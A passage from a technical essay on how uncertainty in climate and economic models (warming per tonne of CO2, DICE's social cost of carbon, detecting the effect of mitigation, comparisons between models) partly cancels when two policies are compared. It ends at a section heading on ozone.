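### Warming per tonne

Each tonne of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same amount of warming, regardless of when it is emitted or how much was emitted before. An extra tonne traps less heat when the air already holds a lot of the gas, but more of that tonne then stays in the air. The ocean's slow response delays some of the warming, but oceans and plants meanwhile absorb some of the gas. These effects roughly offset each other, so warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions.

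The slope of the line is uncertain. Eighty20's *Carbon Overload* reports the IPCC's likely range as 0.27 to 0.63°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a best estimate of 0.45°C. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026), an annual update of the IPCC's main figures, still uses 0.45°C. The warming from any amount of emissions is proportional to this slope.

| Future emissions of carbon dioxide | Low | Best estimate | High |
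|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 billion tonnes | 0.54°C | 0.90°C | 1.26°C |
| 1,000 billion tonnes | 0.27°C | 0.45°C | 0.63°C |
| Difference | 0.27°C | 0.45°C | 0.63°C |

The range for 2,000 billion tonnes is 0.72 degrees wide, and the range for the difference is half as wide. All three ranges extend 40% either side of their best estimates.

The first two ranges overlap between 0.54 and 0.63°C. Treating them as independent, bell-shaped forecasts would give a 14% chance that the lower emissions cause more warming, when the true chance is zero.

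During the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Webster and Reiner (1997), in *Beyond Emissions Paths*, came close to judging the difference between policies by the uncertainty in the absolute outcome. They simulated uncertain economic growth and technology, and concluded that differences between the proposals "may be negligible when viewed in the light of likely uncertainties". But growth is uncertain under every proposal, so that uncertainty is a poor measure of how much the proposals differ. Whether a small difference is worth its cost depends on the size of each. They argue more convincingly that countries may abandon a strict treaty but keep to a weaker one. That risk is specific to each option, so it doesn't cancel when the options are compared.

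Uncertainty about growth can also remain in the difference between two policies if one of them caps emissions. Suppose the world will emit 2,000 ± 500 billion tonnes without a policy, where ± means one standard deviation, and each 1,000 billion tonnes causes 0.45 ± 0.19°C of warming. A policy that removes exactly 1,000 billion tonnes avoids 0.45 ± 0.19°C, since the unknown total cancels. A policy that caps emissions at 1,000 billion tonnes avoids 0.45 ± 0.31°C, because it removes more when emissions would have been higher. The unknown total also cancels in a comparison of two caps.

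The percentages change if we include the warming that has already happened. Forster estimates that humans had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C. If the error in that estimate is independent of the error in the slope, total warming would be about 2.3 ± 0.5°C after another 2,000 billion tonnes and 1.8 ± 0.35°C after another 1,000, where ± now means the likely range. The uncertainty is about 20% of each total and 40% of the difference between them, but in degrees it is still smallest for the difference.

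A government that wants to stay below 2°C needs to forecast total warming. Forster estimates that from the start of 2026 the world could emit another 690 billion tonnes for an 83% chance of staying below 2°C, 1,050 billion for a 50% chance, or 1,800 billion for a 17% chance. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, these budgets would last 16, 25 and 43 years. The uncertainty therefore changes the deadline for reaching zero emissions by decades, even though it doesn't affect whether a cut reduces warming.

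### Several emissions paths in the same climates

Modellers can calculate the difference between two emissions paths by running both through the same set of simulated climates. Farago, McBride and colleagues, in *AR6 updates to RF by GHGs and aerosols lowers the probability*, ran four standard paths using 160,000-member ensembles. Their model varies the strength of climate feedbacks and of the cooling from aerosols, tiny airborne particles such as sulphates from burning coal. They kept only combinations of the two that fit the records of global temperature since 1850 and ocean heat since 1955.

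| Emissions path, from lowest to highest | Chance of staying below 1.5°C at the end of the century | Chance of staying below 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 70% | 100% |
| SSP1-2.6 | 32% | 85% |
| SSP4-3.4 | 3% | 40% |
| SSP2-4.5 | 0% | 8% |

The probability of staying below 2°C is 40% on SSP4-3.4 and 85% on SSP1-2.6. These figures also give the effect of switching paths if SSP1-2.6 is cooler in every simulated climate, as it should be. Any climate that stays below 2°C on SSP4-3.4 then also does so on SSP1-2.6, so switching to SSP1-2.6 keeps warming below 2°C in an additional 45% of the climates. Warming stays below 2°C on both paths in 40% and exceeds it on both in 15%.

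We can also estimate the difference in degrees. Sarofim and colleagues list the carbon emitted from 2020 to 2100 on each path, which converts to about 2,750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for SSP2-4.5 and 990 for SSP1-2.6. Using the IPCC's range for warming per tonne, this carbon dioxide adds 0.7 to 1.7°C on the higher path and 0.3 to 0.6°C on the lower one. With the same warming per tonne applied to both paths, the difference is 0.8°C, with a range of 0.5 to 1.1°C. This leaves out other gases and aerosols, which also differ between the paths.

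Sarofim's 2026 analysis tested whether uncertainty about the emissions path cancels out when estimating the warming caused by a change in emissions. It ran each of 398 paths through each of 841 versions of a climate model, with and without an extra billion tonnes of carbon in 2030. The unknown path becomes the largest source of uncertainty in the temperature itself after about a century, but it hardly affects the warming caused by the extra carbon. Nearly all the uncertainty in that warming comes from the climate's response. Sarofim was still correcting the code and expected details to change, though not the main conclusions.

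### What breaks the pattern

Warming is proportional to total emissions only for carbon dioxide. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so a constant flow of it keeps the temperature roughly steady, whereas a constant flow of carbon dioxide keeps raising it. Forster's carbon budgets assume that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. Greater or lesser success in limiting warming from gases and particles other than carbon dioxide could change the budgets by about 200 billion tonnes in either direction, equivalent to about 0.09°C of warming.

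Aerosols are a bigger problem because many of them cool the planet. Forster estimates that greenhouse gases alone had caused 1.63°C of warming by 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 2.1°C. Other human influences, mainly aerosols, changed the temperature by −0.26°C, with a range of −0.8 to +0.2°C. Each range is a degree wide, but the range for their sum is only 0.6 degrees wide because thermometers measure the sum. If greenhouse gases have warmed the planet more than we think, aerosols must have cooled it more too.

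A policy can separate this pair of errors. If governments clean up air pollution without cutting carbon dioxide, the effect is about as uncertain as the aerosol cooling itself, so the policy difference can be more uncertain than the total warming to date. Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, simulated an end to the three main kinds of aerosol emissions and got 0.16°C of extra warming in 2100. They note that a study using four models more complex than theirs found considerably more warming, perhaps because their simple model leaves out some effects of aerosols on clouds, which would be a structural error in the difference.

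Other feedbacks could make the line curve. Thawing permafrost releases carbon, for example, and the planet may keep warming or start to cool after emissions stop. Forster's central estimate for feedbacks that the slope leaves out is only 7 billion tonnes of the carbon budget. But when Forster includes the uncertainty about these feedbacks, continued warming and other gases, some budgets for a high chance of meeting the stricter limits fall below zero.

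Some slower effects of warming are also roughly proportional to what a policy does. Dickau and Matthews (2026), in *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, simulated storing carbon for a limited time. They found across several emissions scenarios that the sea-level rise and permafrost loss avoided by 2100 were proportional to the amount of carbon stored multiplied by the number of years it stayed out of the air.

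Sea-level rise is not proportional to emissions near a tipping point. In about 5% of the versions of Sarofim's sea-level model, the Antarctic ice sheet is so close to a threshold that an extra billion tonnes of carbon dioxide can push it over. The effect of the extra tonnes then depends on the emissions path, which determines how close the ice is to the threshold. The rise in sea level in these few cases is large enough to dominate the average, so Sarofim reports the median, which rare cases barely affect. But a planner who maximises expected utility has to count those cases, and the median leaves out much of the benefit of a cut in emissions.

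### When people would see the difference

A policy can avoid warming for many years before anyone can see the effect in the temperature record. At the best estimate of warming per tonne of CO2, cutting global emissions by 5% a year instead of holding them at 42 billion tonnes a year avoids about 0.05°C after ten years, 0.15°C after twenty and 0.29°C after thirty. The global temperature varies naturally by around 0.2°C from year to year.

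Even if we could observe the world both with and without an emissions policy, natural variation would not cancel when we compared the two. Changing emissions also changes the weather, and small changes soon grow, so an El Niño year in one world could be an ordinary year in the other. A modeller can give two simulated epidemics the same random numbers, but nobody can do the equivalent with the real climate. Samset and colleagues therefore shifted one of their series by five years so that the natural variation in their two scenarios would not match. Matched variation is right for measuring a policy's effect, but it would make that effect seem visible almost at once.

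Tebaldi and Friedlingstein (2013), in *Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits due to climate inertia and variability*, used five climate models, with three runs per model for a low-emissions path, RCP2.6, and for each of two higher paths, RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. They subtracted every RCP2.6 run from every run of a higher path, which gave 225 series of yearly differences for each higher path. They counted the benefit of lower emissions as detected once a series had a statistically significant upward trend that lasted for the rest of the century.

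Compared with RCP4.5, the median detection date for global temperature was 2045, 25 years after the emissions paths separate, with a 5–95% range of 2022 to 2077. Compared with RCP8.5, the median was 2037 and the range was 2021 to 2055. Detection took longer for regional temperatures because they vary more. The median date for Europe compared with RCP4.5 was 2055. The carbon dioxide concentration varies so little from year to year that the effect on it was detectable within about ten years.

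Of the 225 series, 180 subtract a run of one model from a run of another, so differences in how strongly the models respond do not cancel. Tebaldi and Friedlingstein did this deliberately, because after a policy scientists would have to compare the real temperature with a simulated world without the policy, and they wouldn't know which model to use. The ranges were much narrower when they compared runs of the same model. The real uncertainty is probably between the two, because decades of measurements would rule out some of the models.

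Marotzke (2018), in *Quantifying the irreducible uncertainty in near‐term climate projections*, asked whether people in 2035 would notice that warming had slowed. According to a summary from Marotzke's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology (2019), the study used sets of 100 runs of one climate model, with runs within each set differing only in natural variability, and compared the warming trend for 2021–2035 with the trend for 2006–2020. Samset and colleagues report that warming slowed in 67% of runs with strong emissions cuts and in 45% of runs on RCP4.5. So even with strong cuts, there is a one in three chance that warming speeds up.

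If cuts never turn a slowdown into a speed-up, the two percentages imply that warming slows with or without cuts in 45 of 100 futures, and only because of them in another 22. When a slowdown follows strong cuts, the probability that the cuts caused it is then 22/67, or about one in three. Samset and colleagues got a similar result with another model, in which the cuts made the difference in 20 of 100 futures.

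Samset and colleagues combined a simple climate model with natural variability from 32 runs of a complex one. They compared pairs of simulations with and without a policy, testing whether yearly temperatures since the policy began differed significantly. The effect became visible, by their definition, in the first year when at least two thirds of the pairs passed this test. The effect of following RCP2.6 instead of RCP8.5 became visible in 2035, and instead of RCP4.5 in 2046. They also simulated cutting emissions of one substance at a time from 2020, with all other emissions following RCP4.5.

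| Cut from 2020 | Warming avoided in 2100 | Year the effect becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| All carbon dioxide | 1.05°C | 2033 |
| Carbon dioxide, by 5% a year | 0.74°C | 2044 |
| All methane | 0.19°C | 2039 |
| All nitrous oxide | 0.18°C | 2061 |
| All black carbon (soot) | 0.09°C | 2028 |
| All sulphur | −0.13°C (extra warming) | 2026 |

Ending soot emissions has a visible effect early, because soot leaves the air within days, but it avoids only about an eighth as much warming as the 5% cuts in carbon dioxide. A government that judged its policies by early results would favour cutting soot, and might take the loss of cooling from sulphur as evidence that climate policy had failed.

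Lanson, Pfleiderer and colleagues (2022) objected in *Uncertainty in near-term temperature evolution must not obscure assessments of climate mitigation* that much of the delay in detecting a policy's effect on temperature comes from the statistical test. A test on yearly temperatures has few data points in the first years, so it needs about ten years to detect even a constant difference of 0.15°C. It also checks whether any possible future with the policy can be distinguished from any possible future without it. Scientists can instead estimate how much of the observed warming humans caused, then assess how the policy changed that part.

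This is a fair objection if the question is how much warming the policy has avoided. Researchers already routinely separate human-caused warming from the rest of the observed warming. Forster's estimates put the human-caused rate at 0.27°C per decade for 2016–2025, against an observed 0.30°C. But the likely range for the human-caused rate is 0.2 to 0.4°C per decade, so a modest slowdown would be hard to confirm quickly this way too. The delay that Samset and colleagues calculated is still a good guide to when the public could see the benefit in the raw temperature record.

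More recent studies look for signals with less noise. Samset, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability*, removed the influence of sea-surface temperature patterns. This lowered the observed warming rate for 2011–2020 from 0.35 to 0.24°C per decade, close to the long-term trend, and made the effect of strong emissions cuts detectable earlier. Romanzini-Bezerra and Maycock (2024), in *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation*, suggest watching the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where temperature trends stand out far more clearly from natural variability. A change there could be an early sign that emissions cuts are affecting the climate, but scientists would still need a model to estimate how much surface warming the cuts had avoided.

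## Economic climate models: the social cost of carbon and the net benefit of a policy

To judge whether a policy is worth its cost, economists compare that cost with the damage the policy avoids by limiting warming. They use integrated assessment models, which express both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming in money. They often sum up the damage in one number, the *social cost of carbon*, which is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If it is $30, a measure that prevents emissions for $20 a tonne is worth taking and one that costs $50 a tonne is not.

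The best-known of these models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992. It treats the world as a single economy whose output causes emissions, which cause warming, which reduces output. *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2016) presents a version in which T°C of warming reduces world output by a share aT², where a is 0.227%. Warming of 3°C then reduces output by about 2%, and warming of 6°C by about 8%.

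### From a pulse of emissions to a price per tonne

A modeller can compute the social cost of carbon as follows:

1. Run the model with no extra emissions. This is the baseline.
2. Run it again with everything the same except for a pulse of extra emissions in one year, say a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015.
3. Subtract the damage in the first run from the damage in the second, year by year.
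4. Multiply each year's difference by a discount factor, which converts money in that year into its value in 2015.
5. Add up the results and divide by the size of the pulse.

Nordhaus published DICE's baseline at five-year intervals, which is enough to roughly retrace the calculation. At the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne, the pulse warms the planet by 0.00045°C. The table combines this warming with DICE's baseline and its discount rate, which falls from 5.1% in 2015 to 3.6% in 2100.

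| Year | World output | Baseline warming | Extra damage from the pulse | Value of that damage in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $173 trillion | 1.37°C | $0.48 billion | $0.23 billion |
| 2050 | $296 trillion | 2.13°C | $1.29 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 2075 | $508 trillion | 3.13°C | $3.25 billion | $0.23 billion |
| 2100 | $789 trillion | 4.10°C | $6.61 billion | $0.18 billion |

The sum over all years to 2100, with values interpolated between the published years, is about $19 billion, or $19 a tonne. Nordhaus's figure is $30 a tonne. Damage after 2100 probably accounts for much of the difference, because the values in the last column shrink slowly.

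As a shortcut, DICE calculates the social cost of carbon by dividing the welfare lost through one more tonne of emissions by the welfare gained through one more unit of capital (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*). This is equivalent to taking the difference between runs with and without a very small pulse of emissions.

The method works only if the two runs match closely apart from the pulse. In 2050 the pulse adds $1.29 billion to total damage of about $3 trillion. DICE does not simulate weather, but suppose a modeller added random variation in yearly temperature with a standard deviation of 0.1°C. If each run had its own random weather, the difference in damage for 2050 would vary by about ±$400 billion, about 300 times the effect of the pulse. If both runs have the same weather, nearly all of this variation cancels. A little remains because extra warming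 does slightly more damage in a hot year than in a cool one, but that averages out over the decades.

Economic shocks cancel less completely. DICE counts damage as a share of output, so a recession that cuts output by 5% in both runs also cuts the damage from the pulse by 5%. The recession therefore scales the difference between the runs, though its effect is small if the economy soon recovers.

In DICE, a lasting increase in economic growth raises total climate damage but lowers the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more tonne of emissions, valued today. A richer world has more to lose from warming, but an extra dollar matters less to richer people, so the model discounts the future more heavily. Each extra percentage point of consumption growth raises the discount rate by about 1.45 points, which more than offsets the extra output at risk. In Nordhaus's results, high productivity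 growth leads to 5.3°C of warming in 2100 and a social cost of carbon of $27, while low growth leads to 3.3°C and $53.

The damage coefficient a multiplies the damage in both runs, and therefore their difference, so an error in a does not cancel. If a is 50% too high, the social cost of carbon is 50% too high. Climate sensitivity is also a scale factor, as it was for avoided warming.

The discount rate is applied to the difference between the two policies, so uncertainty about the rate does not cancel. Nordhaus estimates a social cost of carbon of $19 at a constant rate of 5%, $34 at 4%, $72 at 3% and $111 at 2.5%. He left the rate out of his uncertainty analysis because it reflects preferences between generations, which he saw philosophical difficulties in treating as an uncertain fact.

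### Curved damages

In the physical models, the unknown future emissions of the rest of the world hardly affect how much warming an extra tonne causes. They do affect how much damage that warming does. If damage is aT², then an extra warming of d adds

a(T + d)² − aT² = 2aTd + ad²

For a small d the last term is negligible, so the extra damage is about 2aT times the extra warming. The same extra warming therefore does 1.5 times as much damage at 3°C as at 2°C. With Nordhaus's coefficient, an extra tenth of a degree costs 0.09% of world output at 2°C and 0.14% at 3°C.

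If damage were proportional to warming, the baseline temperature T would cancel in the subtraction. Because total damage instead depends on the square of T, the extra damage is proportional to T. Nordhaus's baseline warming in 2100 is 4.22 ± 1.12°C (one standard deviation), an uncertainty of about a quarter. This makes the extra damage in 2100 uncertain by about a quarter and the total damage by about a half, so subtraction still helps somewhat.

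Climate sensitivity affects the extra damage through both the baseline warming T and the extra warming d. The IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne extends 40% either side of its best estimate. If T and d are both at the low end, the extra damage is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 times the central figure, and if both are at the high end, it is 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times. Over this range, the warming avoided by a cut in emissions varies by a factor of 2.3, and the damage avoided varies by a factor of more than 5.

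The shape of the damage curve is uncertain. If damage rose with the cube of warming, the damage from a small amount of further warming would be 2.25 times as large at 3°C as at 2°C. Cai cites a proposal by the economist Martin Weitzman to add a steeper term to the formula, so that 6°C of warming destroys half of world output instead of 8%. Two damage functions can give nearly the same damage for today's climate and still imply very different prices for a tonne of carbon dioxide, because the price depends on the slope of the curve at levels of warming that have not yet occurred.

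### Relative uncertainty in one model

Nordhaus measured how much the results vary when five inputs are uncertain: climate sensitivity, productivity growth, the damage coefficient, the carbon cycle (how fast oceans and plants absorb carbon dioxide) and how fast emissions per dollar of output fall. He divided each input's distribution into five equally likely parts, took one value for each part, and ran all 3,125 combinations in about two hours. He estimated that ordinary random sampling would have taken three months.

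| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100 | 4.22°C | 1.12°C | 26% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration in 2100 | 970 ppm | 413 ppm | 43% |
| Damage in 2100, share of output | 4.3% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Emissions in 2100 | 109 billion tonnes | 105 billion tonnes | 96% |
| World output in 2100 | $1,433 trillion | $1,660 trillion | 116% |
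| Social cost of carbon in 2015 | $34.5 | $32.5 | 94% |

(One of Nordhaus's summary tables gives other values for the last column. These are the standard deviations divided by the means, which agree with his appendix.)

The social cost of carbon is a difference between two matched runs, but in percentage terms it is about as uncertain as emissions in 2100 and far more uncertain than warming. Its 5th to 95th percentile range is $5 to almost $100. Matching the runs removes errors that add the same amount to both, but the main unknowns in DICE are scale factors that multiply one another. The multiplication also makes the distribution lopsided. The average is $34.5, about 15% higher than the $30 that DICE gives when every input has its average value, so uncertainty is a reason for a higher carbon price. Nordhaus draws the same conclusion and argues against waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved.

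He also let one input vary at a time, with the others fixed at their average values. The next table gives the resulting standard deviation as a percentage of the standard deviation when all five vary. Each column adds up to more than 100% because the variances of independent inputs add up, but their standard deviations don't.

| Uncertain input | Warming in 2100 | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
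| Productivity growth | 60% | 38% |
| Climate sensitivity | 61% | 35% |
| Carbon cycle | 23% | 6% |
| Emissions per dollar of output | 17% | 0% |
| Damage coefficient | 1% | 54% |

Different inputs matter for forecasting the absolute outcome and for forecasting the difference between two policies. Better data on emissions per dollar of output would improve the forecast of warming without changing the social cost of carbon. Better data on damages would change the social cost of carbon without improving the forecast of warming.

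The 0% for emissions per dollar is surprising, because higher emissions lead to a warmer baseline, and damages rise faster as the temperature rises, so each tonne should be more costly. Nordhaus's explanation is that the change affects marginal damages and marginal costs almost equally. DICE's equations suggest another explanation. The share of a tonne that stays in the air doesn't rise with total emissions in DICE, so each tonne causes less warming when emissions are higher. But each bit of warming then does more damage, and the two effects roughly offset each other.

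### Models that agree about warming and disagree about damage

All these results assume that DICE has the right structure. *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2015) compares the uncertainty within each of six models with the differences between them. The modellers ran each model for 125 combinations of population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity, once without climate policy and once with a fast-rising carbon tax. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each model's results and used the formulas to estimate outcomes for a million random draws of the three inputs.

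The models gave similar forecasts of warming without a policy, with medians between 3.6 and 4.2°C in 2100. Uncertainty about the inputs accounted for 94% of the variance in warming, and differences between the models for only 6%. But differences between the models accounted for about four fifths of the variance in the social cost of carbon, which only three of the six models could calculate because the others don't include damages.

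| Model | Average warming in 2100 | Average social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 3.88°C | $21.87 |
| WITCH | 3.75°C | $15.47 |
| FUND | 3.72°C | $2.75 |

The three models' forecasts of warming are within 5% of each other, and their estimates of the social cost of carbon differ eightfold. The main reason is FUND's damage function, which gives much lower damages than the other two. (Cai's review cites a later version of this study as finding that inputs matter more than model structure even for the social cost of carbon. The 2015 paper makes that quantity the one exception.)

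By contrast, the three acid-rain models forecast different levels for lakes but similar changes. Climate economists have more ways to check a model's level than its damages. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that the climate models' baselines agree because modellers have compared results so often and may have revised their models to match. Such agreement is weak evidence that the models are right, and we can learn little from it about how they respond to a change. When the researchers raised climate sensitivity by 1°C, warming in 2100 rose by about 1°C in the most responsive model and by only 0.4°C in the least responsive.

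Estimates of the social cost of carbon also change a lot when modellers revise their models. Nordhaus compared the 2016 version of DICE with the average results of the 2013 version in the six-model study.

| Quantity | DICE-2013 | DICE-2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100 | 3.88°C | 4.22°C | +9% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration in 2100 | 939 ppm | 970 ppm | +3% |
| Emissions in 2100 | 128 billion tonnes | 109 billion tonnes | −14% |
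| Social cost of carbon | $21.87 | $34.49 | +58% |

The two studies varied different inputs, so the revisions to the model don't explain all of these changes. Nordhaus estimates that the social cost of carbon rose by about 50% between the two versions, even though he cut the damage coefficient by 15% after finding errors in a survey of damage estimates. That cut alone would have lowered the social cost of carbon by 15%, so the other revisions, such as faster economic growth, must have raised it by about three quarters.

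Even a numerical choice such as the length of the time step can matter. Early versions of DICE used ten-year steps, which Cai reports made the optimal carbon tax up to about 50% higher than yearly steps did. The baseline and pulse runs use the same time steps and so share this error, but it doesn't cancel because it changes the size of the pulse's effect.

### The net benefit of a whole policy

The social cost of carbon puts a price on one small change in emissions. Estimating the net benefit of a policy that changes emissions for decades requires the same subtraction on a larger scale, with the policy's cost deducted. Nordhaus used DICE to find the optimal policy, which is the path of carbon prices with the highest welfare, and simulated that policy in the same 3,125 futures as the baseline. Here welfare is roughly the present value of all future consumption, in 2010 dollars.

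| | Mean welfare | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $3,838 trillion | $2,978 trillion |
| Optimal policy | $3,873 trillion | $2,982 trillion |

The policy gains $35 trillion on average, about 1% of either standard deviation. An analyst who treated the two distributions as independent would put the chance that the policy beats the baseline at 50.3%. The correct figure is 100%, because Nordhaus let the optimal policy adapt to each future, which guarantees that it is at least as good as the baseline in every one.

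His tables give the two distributions separately. From these alone, the standard deviation of the gain could be anywhere between $4 trillion and almost $6,000 trillion. He ran both policies in the same futures, so he could have calculated the distribution of the gain without more runs. Gillingham and colleagues could have done the same, since they ran every model with and without the carbon tax for the same inputs, but the distributions they discuss are for the case without it.

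Real governments can't adapt a policy to a future they don't know, so a fixed policy can turn out worse than the baseline. The table uses Nordhaus's central estimates to show how. It gives the present values of two policies relative to the baseline, and the last column gives the factor by which the damage coefficient would have to be multiplied for each policy to break even.

| Policy | Damage avoided | Extra cost of cutting emissions | Net benefit | Break-even multiple |
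|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | $50 trillion | $20 trillion | $30 trillion | 0.40 |
| Limit warming to 2.5°C | $91 trillion | $134 trillion | −$43 trillion | 1.47 |

Nordhaus gives the damage coefficient a standard deviation of half its mean. If the coefficient is normally distributed and everything else is at its central value, there is an 11% chance that the optimal path costs more than it saves and a 17% chance that the 2.5°C limit saves more than it costs. The coefficient multiplies the damage under both options, so it can't change whether a policy reduces damage. But it doesn't multiply the cost of cutting emissions, so it can change the sign of the net benefit.

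In *Trapped Between Two Tails*, Lemoine and McJeon (2013) used GCAM, one of the six models, to compare limits of 450 and 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The 500 limit had a positive net benefit in a broad range of futures. The 450 limit did only if damages were larger than economists usually assume, several technological breakthroughs made it cheaper to cut emissions, or the discount rate was low. The result was more sensitive to technology and damages than to warming.

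Uncertainty about warming might matter less to the choice between two concentration targets than people expect, as a rough calculation shows. Each time the carbon dioxide concentration doubles from its preindustrial level of about 280 parts per million, eventual warming rises by the climate sensitivity. With Nordhaus's sensitivity of 3.1 ± 0.84°C, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause 2.6 ± 0.7°C of warming at 500 parts per million and 2.1 ± 0.6°C at 450, a difference of 0.47 ± 0.13°C. The cost of reaching the stricter target depends on technologies that may never work. The looser target needs fewer of them, so much of the uncertainty about cost affects only the stricter target.

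### Rechecking the transport scenarios

*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, the study of private cars, compared the current trajectory with a package of policies consistent with the 2°C target. It combined the errors of the two scenarios as if they were independent, although it varied the same inputs in both. The published sensitivity table has enough detail to redo the calculation with the inputs paired. The figures below are changes in total emissions up to 2050.

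| Change to an input | Policy scenario | Current trajectory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fall more slowly with experience (rate 5 points lower) | −13.1% | +6.7% | −19.8 |
| Consumers discount the future more (rate 10 points higher) | −16.1% | −2.2% | −14.0 |
| Consumers discount the future less (rate 10 points lower) | +14.3% | +2.5% | +11.8 |
| Fuel efficiency figure 20% higher | +7.9% | +1.9% | +6.0 |
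| Non-financial value of motorcycles 10% lower | −2.7% | −2.5% | −0.1 |

Like the commuter's bridge, the motorcycle input moves both scenarios by the same amount, so it nearly cancels out of the difference between them. The first input moves them in opposite directions, so the difference is more uncertain than either scenario.

Taking the square root of the summed squares, as the study did, gives a combined error of 28% for the policy scenario and 14% for the current trajectory. The study treated these errors as independent and put the error in the comparison at 31%. Pairing each input with itself across the two scenarios gives 30%. The independence assumption was wrong in principle but barely changed the emissions result, because the correlation between the two scenarios' errors is only about 0.1. The comparison would be less uncertain than the policy scenario alone only if that correlation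 were above 0.24.

This shows that two runs of one model need not have highly correlated errors. The policies change which vehicles people buy, so the same change in an input acts on two different fleets. The larger figure of about 60% comes from the shares of particular kinds of vehicle, where errors were greater than for emissions.

The study also counts raising and lowering the same input as two separate errors, which inflates every total by a factor of up to about 1.4, and pairing doesn't correct this.

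### The best policy on average and the average of the best policies

Nordhaus's optimal policy assumes that someone learns in 2015 which future will happen and then sets the right carbon price for it. He calls this "learn, then act". Averaging over 3,125 futures gives the average of the policies that are best for each one, which isn't generally the policy a government should choose while it is still uncertain.

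For example, suppose each unit of emissions avoided is worth 10. Cutting x units costs x²/2 if clean technology turns out well and 2x² if it turns out badly, and the two are equally likely. If the government knew how the technology would turn out, it would cut 10 units in the good case and 2.5 in the bad case, an average of 6.25. If it has to choose before it knows, its expected net benefit is 10x − 1.25x², which is highest at x = 4. Cutting 4 units gives an expected net benefit of 20, while cutting 6.25 gives only 13.7. The average of the two best policies is too large a cut because the extra units cost so much in the bad case.

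Averaging over runs also exaggerates how well policy will work. The average net benefit is 31.25 across the two cases in which the government knows the technology, and no government can achieve that without this knowledge. The gap between 31.25 and 20, the best expected net benefit without it, is the expected value of perfect information.

The gap can be small, and it can go in the other direction. Nordhaus tested a simplified problem with 32 futures, each combining extreme values of the five inputs. In one version the government learned in 2015 which future it faced, and in the other it learned this only in 2050 and had to set a single path of carbon prices until then. The 2015 price averaged $34 with early learning and was $36 with late learning, about 6% higher. Learning early was worth $3.7 trillion. Nordhaus concluded that averaging over runs is a reasonable approximation in DICE, though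 he cautioned that abrupt changes in the climate or economy might alter this.

Other economists have built uncertainty into the decision itself. In their recursive models, which Lemoine and Rudik (2017) reviewed, a policymaker chooses a policy in each period knowing that more information will arrive later. Cai objects that each run in random sampling solves a problem without uncertainty, so the method leaves out people's aversion to uncertainty. He also describes DSICE, a recursive version of DICE that he helped to build, in which growth is random and the climate may cross a tipping point at an unknown date.

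In DSICE, the risk of a tipping point raises the social cost of carbon substantially, because each tonne of emissions avoided makes the event slightly less likely. Once the event happens, the social cost of carbon drops at once, even though most of the damage is still to come, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. In a version with five interacting tipping points, the initial social cost of carbon was almost eight times as high as without them. A pulse of emissions in an ordinary run of DICE would not capture this effect, because the pulse doesn't change the probability of a tipping event.

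The structure of the models is still uncertain. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models by combining published versions of the climate, the economy, damages and the cost of cutting emissions. They found the best policy for each model, tested each policy in all 100 models, and chose among the policies by minimax regret.

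The chosen policy ends net emissions of carbon dioxide by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Peak warming under the chosen policy averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C, but it reaches as much as 5°C under the other policies.

Cutting emissions quickly is the better choice because emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Most of this difference comes from the damage function and the assumed path of population and economic growth, which are also the parts of the models that researchers know least about. Regret is highest in models where warming slows economic growth permanently, instead of reducing output only in the year it occurs.

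Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest average welfare when all 100 models have equal weight. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax regret policy, which they take as evidence that averaging over models leads to weaker action. But the candidate with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, which is puzzling because minimising average regret should amount to maximising average welfare. Average regret is the average welfare of the best policy for each model minus the average welfare of the chosen policy, and the first term doesn't depend on the choice.

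The thirty-year gap must have another source. The policy with the highest average welfare wasn't one of the 100 candidates, so the two searches covered different sets of policies. Converting welfare into regret may also have given some models more weight than others. Much of the apparent effect of avoiding regret may therefore come from the design of the comparison.

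## Testing whether models predict differences better than levels

Subtracting one run of a model from another cancels any additive error the two runs share, even if the model is bad. This cancellation doesn't show whether the model's errors about the real world cancel too.

Whether models predict differences better than levels is hard to test, because researchers can observe the outcome of only one policy. They have therefore relied on indirect evidence from sudden policy changes, simulations in which they know the true outcomes, comparisons between models, and old forecasts.

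### Ozone after a cut in emissions

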